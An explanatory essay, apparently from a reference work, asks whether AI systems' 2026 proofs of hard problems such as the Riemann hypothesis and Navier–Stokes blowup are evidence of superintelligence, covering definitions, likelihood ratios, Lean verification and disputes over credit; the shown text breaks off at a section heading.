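# Is an AI's success at hard mathematics evidence of superintelligence?

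## What superintelligence means and how an achievement can be evidence for it

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. The newsletter Understanding AI described two possibilities: AI may be frighteningly close to superintelligence, or the ability behind the proof may not extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. In the second case, it said, people could soon have machines that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding.

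### Superintelligence and the superhuman specialist

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its usual meaning in his 2014 book of that name. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online group, quotes his definition: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Exceeding humans in only one domain doesn't meet this definition, so a pocket calculator isn't superintelligent even though it greatly exceeds every human at long division.

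The idea is older than the book. Wilks (2019), in a Gresham College lecture, traced it to a warning by Alan Turing in 1951 and to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His definition is slightly stricter than Bostrom's, because "all" allows no exceptions. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. This follows because his definition covers every intellectual activity, including machine design. A machine that surpasses people only at proving theorems would not necessarily design better machines, unless designing machines turns out to be a lot like proving theorems.

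No theorem, however hard, satisfies either definition. A single result can at most be a sign of something broader.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", made the distinction into a grid. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.) One axis is performance: how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so that a program's written English competes only against literate people. The other axis is generality, the range of tasks on which the system performs that well. With some of the examples from the paper, the grid looks like this:

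| Performance | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
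| Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet (superintelligence) |

Stockfish, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, are superhuman specialists, meaning each is better than all humans at one kind of task but not at most others. Superintelligence is in the same row of the grid but in the column for systems that can do a wide range of tasks. The argument over the Riemann proof is about how far superhuman ability at one kind of task is from superhuman ability across that wider range.

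A superhuman specialist can have weaknesses even within its own task. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a forum essay, gives a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A person can see that the game is a draw. Stockfish, which relies heavily on deep search, rates White as clearly winning until someone plays the moves out.

Language models are harder to place on the grid than chess programs. Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks, and they allow that it may do a few tasks at a much higher level. In September 2023 they put the leading models at "Emerging", the lowest level of general AI, and gave mathematics as an example of what the models were still poor at. A later model could outdo every human mathematician but stay mediocre at most other work. It would then count as a superhuman specialist,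 even though it could converse about anything. Unlike Stockfish, which only plays chess, such a model would do many other things passably, which raises the question of whether its other abilities would also reach a superhuman level.

Having only two columns makes the grid less useful for this purpose. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticised it for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. A model that mastered mathematics, then programming, then physics would move up their scale but could stay in the same column of the grid.

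It is also easier to show that a system lacks breadth than to show that it has it. Morris and colleagues point out that a system falls short of a given level of general intelligence if there are tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. Showing that it has reached the level takes a wide battery of tests, and they did not propose one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework that builds on theirs, finds that existing tests still miss the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also summarises the researcher François Chollet's worry that a test score measures skill, which enough training data can produce without any general reasoning ability. Because there is no accepted measure of breadth, people fall back on single spectacular results.

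### Language models, agents and proofs

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. To write an answer, it picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Many then train it further on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that must pass a test, adjusting the numbers to make successful attempts more likely. The signal from such a check is called a verifiable reward.

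An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes an instruction, perhaps to search a library or run a calculation. The software around it (the harness) carries this out and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next instruction. This can go on for thousands of steps, and the harness can run many attempts side by side. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis, did not find a proof but produced a new result as an unintended by-product, which two of the company's mathematicians then examined. So "an AI proved it" is shorthand for a combination of model, harness, computing time and usually some people, and the ability shown may belong to any of these.

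A mathematical proof is a chain of statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement is an axiom (an assumption that mathematicians accept as a starting point) or follows from earlier statements by a rule of logic. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2*a* and 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(*a* + *b*), which is twice a whole number, so the sum of two even numbers is always even. Testing a million pairs would not prove this, since the next pair might fail. Proofs in journals skip the steps that an expert reader can fill in, and unnoticed mistakes tend to be in those steps.

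### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, and mathematicians took it up afterwards. A small piece of code called the kernel compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that if the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms no matter how anyone found the proof. So when a language model finds a proof, nobody has to trust the model, or even read its output, to know that the steps hold.

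The kernel could itself contain a bug. Programmers have therefore written several kernels independently, in different programming languages, reasoning that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

People can still fool themselves or others with Lean code that runs without errors. The Lean community's guide for anyone who claims a result, *Did you prove it?*, lists ways this can happen. A user can add a false axiom or skip a proof with the command `sorry`. Both are easy to catch because another command prints every axiom a proof depends on, and that list should contain only Lean's three standard ones.

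Problems with the statement are harder to catch. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but it can't check that this statement is the one a mathematician had in mind. A user can define the statement 2+2=5 and give it a name without proving it. A user can also write something complicated, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it, even though it is a different, much easier proposition. A user can even redefine the whole numbers so that a familiar formula no longer means what it appears to mean. Someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics therefore has to read the statement and confirm that it means what was intended.

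For the Riemann hypothesis, other people had done that work in advance, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose what counted as success. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and Mathlib's maintainers had checked the translation. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that when Alpöge released his files, two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement.

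A Lean check does not provide an understanding of why the theorem is true, as Maier notes. It also does not show where the ideas came from, how much of the route a human chose, or how many failed attempts came first. Anyone who wants to infer something about the system from the theorem needs those facts.

### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first of those probabilities divided by the other, and it fixes how far a belief should move. Write *H* for the hypothesis and *E* for the observation:

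$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

In words, the odds after the observation are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The starting probability, or prior, must not be zero, or nothing could ever shift it. (Good worked in this tradition and gave even the existence of God a small positive probability for that reason, as an article on Gizmodo recounts.)

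The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Before hearing of the proof, someone gives a 10% chance that superintelligence is near, say within five years. They think that if it is near, the proof had a 90% chance of appearing. They still need to estimate the chance that a specialist system would have produced the proof even if superintelligence is far off.

Suppose an AI that isn't superintelligent would have a 0.6 chance of succeeding. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds of superintelligence go from 1:9 to 1.5:9, and its probability rises from 10% to about 14%. If that chance is 0.1 instead, the ratio is 9, the odds become 9:9, and the probability rises from 10% to 50%.

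Of 1,000 imaginary worlds, 100 have superintelligence near, and 90 of those contain the proof. Of the other 900 worlds, 540 contain the proof if a specialist would probably have found it, but only 90 do if a specialist would probably have failed. Learning that the proof exists rules out every world without it. Superintelligence is then near in 90 of the 630 remaining worlds (about 14%) in the first case, and in 90 of the 180 remaining worlds (50%) in the second.

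The dispute over the Riemann proof is mostly about the specialist's chance. Few people doubt that a nearly superintelligent system could prove hard theorems, and the 0.9 matters less. Lowering it to 0.6 while keeping the specialist's chance at 0.1 still gives an answer of 40%. A simpler explanation of a success is one that requires less ability than the success seemed to show. For example, the model may have found the answer in print, or a human expert may have supplied the decisive idea. Each such explanation is a reason to raise the specialist's chance. If a complete proof were sitting in an old journal, a decent search program would have found it whether or not superintelligence was near, and the ratio would be close to 1. Lean rules out the possibility that the proof is wrong, but not these simpler explanations.

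Other arguments can lower the specialist's chance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety. He granted that with earlier results one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But he argued that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. If he is right about that, luck in the choice of problem explains less of the AI's success.

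Anyone who puts the specialist's chance at 0.6 should, on the numbers above, have given the proof a probability of 0.63, and hardly anybody did. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The forecast is only weak support for the lower figure, because the forecasters may have doubted that any system, specialist or otherwise, would produce a proof so soon. If both chances are divided by ten, to 0.09 and 0.06, the proof has a probability of only about 6%, but the ratio stays at 1.5, so the added surprise doesn't make it stronger evidence.

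Likelihood ratios can simply be multiplied together only if the results are independent. Ten independent results with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise a 10% prior to about 87%, but results from the same model, or from models trained in much the same way, are not independent. A system that has proved one very hard theorem would be likely to prove more even if it were only a specialist in mathematics, so the later theorems are little evidence of whether it can do anything else.

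### Three claims that people run together

The example above was about the claim that superintelligence is near. The same proof prompts two other claims, and each of the three has its own prior and ratio.

One possible claim is that the system is already superintelligent. People have said this about specialized systems before. *is superintelligence here already*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took AlphaZero's mastery of three games as proof that AI had already far surpassed human intelligence. By Bostrom's definition, the claim is false if the system is no better than people in a fair number of ordinary domains. The prior should therefore be low, because the claim has to be consistent with everything already known about the system's failures. If the prior is one in a thousand, a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the probability to just under 1%.

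The claim that superintelligence is near is a forecast, so AI's present failures do not refute it. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Canaries warned miners of gas before it harmed them, so the comparison implies that the danger has yet to arrive. His other comparison, to a private company that announces a million tons of uranium enriched to 15% when weapons need 90%, has the same implication. The pace of progress alone can be evidence that superintelligence is near. If AI succeeded at mathematics a decade earlier than forecast, forecasts for other fields may also be too slow, but only to the extent that progress in those fields has the same causes.

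Finally, one can claim that the method behind the result will lead to superintelligence. This claim is about how developers build systems, so it could hold even if this system knows only mathematics. It is also separate from the claim that superintelligence is near, since the method might take decades to get there, or superintelligence might arrive soon by some other route. Yudkowsky argues that the methods should generalise to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". On its own, this excludes tasks that have no automatic check, such as planning a wedding well. But he counts making AI better at making AI among the things that people can test. If he is right, the process Good described, in which machines build better machines, could start without a system that has broad abilities. Parts of AI research do have a clear score, such as whether a change makes training faster.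 It is much less obvious that anyone can score the choice of which experiment is worth running.

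## What language models have proved, and how

We depend on the people involved to tell us how much of a proof came from the model, and most of them work for the companies that make these models.

### From the Olympiad to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school pupils write full proofs for six problems over two days. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six, a gold-medal score. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth. Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu of the OpenAI team told Scientific American that this was progress, because language models tend to give a confident wrong answer when they have no right one. The people who set the Olympiad already know the solutions, so the results showed that a model could write a correct proof, but not that it could find a proof no one already had.

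A language model first solved a well-known open problem on 20 May 2026. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square into two equilateral triangles gives five. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than *n*. More exactly, for any exponent above 1, the maximum is less than *n* raised to that exponent once *n* is large enough. To disprove this, one must find a fixed exponent above 1 and arrangements of arbitrarily many points in which the number of such pairs exceeds *n* raised to that exponent.

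An unreleased OpenAI model produced a disproof of the conjecture. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company found it while evaluating the model and routinely tests models on open research problems, so people at least chose the question. TensorFeed, a technology news site, reported that the mathematicians Sawin and Gowers had already checked the proof for gaps. By July there was also a formal proof that the conjecture is false. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, listed it at 1.2 million lines and described it as "human-in-the-loop", meaning that people steered the software that wrote it.

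On 19 July, Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. These use polynomials to send each point to a new point. The conjecture was that if such a map stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo it. A counterexample is an explicit list of polynomials, so checking one is much easier than finding it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported that several independent mathematicians had verified this one, and that the mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem to Alpöge. In August, OpenAI published ten more results and said that each solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one.

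### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid that has constant density and doesn't compress, they are:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each place and time. The left-hand side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves, and the right-hand side contains the causes of that acceleration. Differences in the pressure *p* push the parcel, viscosity (internal friction, with strength *ν*) evens out differences in speed, and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid doesn't compress.

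The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly will do so for ever, or whether its speed at some point can grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call the second outcome a singularity, or a blowup. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean that the equations fail to describe the fluid. The practical consequences are small. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that real fluids consist of molecules, while the equations assume that one can zoom in for ever.

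The official description of the problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, offers four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them settles it. A and B say that with no outside force the motion always stays smooth. C and D say that it can break down, and they allow an outside force as long as the force is itself smooth. (The two statements in each pair differ in whether space goes on for ever or repeats itself.)

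The condition on the force is essential because, without it, anyone could write down a whirlpool that speeds up without limit and define *f* as whatever makes the equation balance. That force would usually become infinite along with the whirlpool, so the force would be imposing the blowup. The hard part is finding a motion in which the other terms grow without bound but cancel so precisely that the force left over stays smooth.

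On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had found a fluid flow that blows up. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex. The vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks and speeds up while the total energy stays finite. This proves statements C and D of the official problem, so it answers the official question. It doesn't show whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force, which many people would take the problem to be about.

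### What OpenAI's people and agents each did

OpenAI launched the effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. It set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier questions. The agents worked in groups, and each could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in its group. Some groups were given the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that require a proof that the motion stays smooth, and others the versions that require a proof that it can break down.

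One of the easier questions was about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and, according to OpenAI, proved that a blowup can occur even with no outside force. The staff hadn't expected this. They decided Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave those agents the Euler solution. They encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to share the most useful ideas from each group with the others. They also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

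The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It produced a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens (words or pieces of words that the model writes).

According to OpenAI, people didn't write the mathematics, but they used an intermediate success to choose which problem to pursue, and they arranged for ideas to move between groups. Including versions C and D took no special insight, since Fefferman's description lists them and the staff tried every version.

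In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the cost of the computing at $15 million or more. His figure matches a calculation by the programmer Simon Willison, who multiplied the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI reported by the public price of GPT-6 Astra. But those tokens cover every problem that the agents attempted. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. That is closer to OpenAI's own figures, which were "millions of dollars" in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) and several million in an estimate that the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck gave Quanta Magazine. All of these figures are rough, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what its internal model costs to run, and none includes the cost of training it.

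### The human method behind the proof

The general strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. Since 2013, most researchers on these problems had used computers to simulate a promising flow and then proved that the numerical errors were too small to matter. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa introduced a method that needs no computer. Quanta Magazine describes it as an infinite cascade of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, and the layers add up to a solution that blows up.

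The forces also add up, which was a problem because a sum of infinitely many smooth forces need not be smooth. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had constructed a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but with a force too rough to qualify for the prize. The remaining task was to build a cascade whose total force stays smooth.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, were also working on this step, with help from several companies' models. Buckmaster said progress was slow for most of a year. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes the Euler problem as a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes. Alpöge and Buckmaster published their work late on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement.

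Aaronson says all sides agree that the Navier–Stokes work built on the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so the agents didn't invent the strategy. They supplied the step from a rough force to a smooth one, with viscosity present, which two specialists had not managed in years of work on the method. Fefferman was thrilled by the solution and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

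### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster rejects OpenAI's version of events. Scientific American reported his allegation that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress during the previous week and adopted the same method to solve the full problem. Bubeck denied this, saying that OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem by totally different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's.

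OpenAI concedes that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first on the Euler problem with a force. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before publication and that nobody looked up their user data. But the two had used OpenAI's products in their research. The company says it can't rule out that de-identified data from this use helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Buckmaster has said that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data.

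The quarrel also has a personal side. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster alleged that Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

In judging what the model can do, the possible leak matters more than who deserves credit. If the training data contained Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished drafts, the agents might have started much closer to a solution than the public literature would have allowed. There is no public evidence that this happened. The rumour that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes certainly reached OpenAI. It was wrong in its details, since they believed they had a blowup only for an easier version. But hearing that a famous problem has just been solved is useful even without the method, because it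 is a reason to spend millions of dollars on that problem now.

### How far others have checked it

OpenAI published a 166-page written proof and a proof in Lean. Aaronson wrote in mid-September that probably no human had yet read and understood the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in a paper of 6 October that the two proofs don't correspond, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science. When a model translates a proof into Lean, it can end up proving the theorem by another route. Even if the Lean proof is sound, then, it doesn't guarantee that the written argument has no gap, and mathematicians still have to check the 166 pages themselves.

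On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, a blowup with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed it the same day, along with a claimed proof of the corresponding result for the Euler equations. According to Torres's summary, Tao considered both proofs readable by humans but the Navier–Stokes proof incomplete. The established Navier–Stokes result is therefore still OpenAI's, which includes an outside force.

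### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. Mathematicians now call this "The Drop", according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Counts differ, partly because some sources counted papers and others counted results. The Next Web reported 722 papers, Understanding AI 706 significant results, and Quanta Magazine, as Torres summarises it, 377 results. Two papers may bear on the same problem, so 722 is not a count of solved problems.

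Most of the 377 were each produced from a single prompt, with nobody guiding the model between the question and the answer, so the human contribution to them was much smaller than it was for Navier–Stokes. However, the harness can run many attempts from one prompt. The list also includes only successes, so calculating a success rate would require knowing how many problems the same method failed to solve.

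Many of the papers came with Lean proofs, but on 12 November Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote that many of the results had not yet had the necessary tests. By Torres's account, Buzzard wants people to confirm that the code compiles, proves the intended statement and doesn't exploit a bug in Lean's kernel. Until someone has done this for a given result, its Lean file is only a promising sign.

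At least one item in the release mattered to later work. Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge's timeline of his work on the Riemann hypothesis begins with OpenAI's announcement that day about "Stepanov determinants".

### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, this is an endless sum that also equals an endless product:

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots=\prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

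The product has one factor for each prime number, so the function carries information about the primes. The function has one natural extension to complex numbers, which have the form *x* + *iy*, where *i* is the square root of −1 and *x* is called the real part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the other points have real part exactly 1/2, and so lie on one vertical line.

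The Riemann hypothesis means that the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. A standard formula estimates 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498, a difference of 130. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the error for numbers up to *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, which is 1,000 for a million. A single zero off the line would make the errors grow faster than that.

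Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are close relatives of the zeta function, and mathematicians use them to count primes of a particular kind, such as those that end in 7. The proof doesn't cover every function for which people have made a similar conjecture, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes.

### What Alpöge chose and what Claude added

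Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the dates from Alpöge's own four-page note. He began serious work on 6 October and tried several approaches. On 15 November, combining methods gave him the breakthrough, and a day later he had a proof of the generalized hypothesis. As far as is known, the work took about six weeks of an expert's time, plus however much computing Claude used.

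The proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that certain equations don't have too many solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, as *x*³ does at *x* = 0. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. If every solution is a zero *m* times over, there can be at most *D*/*m* solutions, so the method works well when *m* is large.

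Mathematicians differentiate a polynomial to check that a zero is repeated. The obstacle to carrying the argument over to whole numbers was that they have no such derivative. Alpöge says he had seen two different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and that he "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting". This led the two of them to consider a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link would imitate one repetition of a zero.

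Claude suggested that the chain for a weighted count of the primes up to *X* should have √*X* links, or 1,000 links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge chose this as the one line that would make his fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that there had been tens of such moments. He said that Claude had far outpaced him by the end.

Alpöge's own contribution was substantial. He picked the problem, recognised the promising ingredients and chose the setting in which to combine them. But he credits Claude with crucial steps and, according to Hindustan Times, admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He relied on a machine-written summary to describe those parts and warned that his description "might make zero sense".

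Nearly everything in this account comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before his announcement. He called the timing "horrible" and said that a cynical reading of it was false. His admission that he doesn't fully understand the proof counts in favour of his account, because a mathematician who had quietly done the hard parts himself would be unlikely to need a machine to explain them.

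An earlier attempt, on the Riemann hypothesis, offers a rough comparison. Anthropic set Claude to work on it in August, and the staff did little beyond telling it to "believe in itself" and "keep going". Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of Claude vet the approaches. Along the way, it produced a result about the share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line, where the hypothesis says they all lie. The number theorist James Maynard saw no way to get from any of these approaches to the full hypothesis. The magazine points out that even a share of 100% would allow exceptions, because a few zeros off the line would not change the percentage when infinitely many are on it.

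Three months later, with Alpöge choosing the direction, Claude succeeded. His choices may explain the difference, but he also had OpenAI's October results to start from, and Claude may have improved. The two attempts do show that encouragement alone wasn't enough in August.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, about seven times the size of Mathlib, but published no written proof. Checking began within hours and went much further than the public checking of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

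Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled every file without errors and confirmed that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also tested whether the proof assumed its own conclusion and found no sign that it did. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that an independent rebuild, on a machine with no network access, exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte exported proof file.

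On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in it. Two of the checking programs they used, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The communities also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so no malicious code in Alpöge's files could interfere. The number theorist Daniel Litt thought the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", even though no human yet understood it.

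The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. This does not indicate doubt about the proof, since the institute will consider a prize only after a proof has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

### The 250,000 pages and the short version

Alpöge had said there was no written proof because a machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Newspapers repeated the figure, and on 23 November he apologised and said it had been a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as explaining that he hadn't wanted to attach a "slop writeup" to such a problem, and since he couldn't produce anything readable he "went off the Lean to lengthmaxx", slang for making something as long as possible. He added that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The page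 count is therefore not evidence of how hard the theorem is.

Volunteers had already tried to cut the code down. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports one project's finding that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the files. The rest builds the tools for it, many of them established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. When the volunteers deleted everything the main theorems didn't use, the code shrank by only about 8%, and the result didn't compile.

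On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and the team gave direction and suggestions. Sernau said unrolling the definitions into one long, flat proof had worked well because it allowed simplifications across the original files. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, and the short version takes one or two hours on an ordinary one.

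An outside developer complained in the comments that Anthropic had beaten him to it. He said he had redone about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines, using a single OpenAI agent on a $100 subscription. Nobody seems to have checked his claim, but if it is roughly right, shortening a known proof takes far less computing power than the big companies have.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had checked the compact version by 26 November and found no errors. He is also trying to explain the mathematics, with help from Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that his draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

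Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* outlines what Rubinstein has found so far. He sets out the core of the argument in 15 steps, which link the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible yet limited in size. These properties conflict, since a nonzero whole number that is divisible by 2 ten times over must be at least 1,024. The conflict leads to the exponent 1/2 in the hypothesis. It plays much the same part as Stepanov's use of repeated zeros, since a polynomial of limited degree can't have too many of them.

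Two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, have appeared. AI wrote much of both, and no independent person has reviewed either in full. On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to a wider family of zeta functions. Its Lean code compiles, but it assumes three outside theorems as extra axioms, and somebody still has to confirm that the code states them correctly. The extension is therefore less certain than Alpöge's theorem, which needs no extra axioms.

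### Masullo's human-written draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted another claimed proof of the generalized hypothesis, 940 pages long and written without AI. Its author, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, including Brian Conrad, who had been reading it since. Vakil released it a year earlier than planned.

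About eight hours later he added that several people had reported problems they found in the manuscript with the help of AI models. Masullo himself says it is far from ready. It isn't yet evidence that a person would have proved the hypothesis at about the same time anyway.

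## The case that mathematical success is a warning of superintelligence

When Alpöge announced his proof, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reported a sarcastic reply from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun pointed out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice.

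Most people who find the proofs alarming claim less than Musk did. They think superintelligence may be near, or that present methods lead to it, and cars that still need drivers are much weaker evidence against either claim. They have four main arguments: that people had already named this problem as a warning sign, that the proof greatly surprised forecasters, that the methods behind it should work on many other problems, and that those who said such an event would alarm them should keep their word.

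### Whether people named the test in advance

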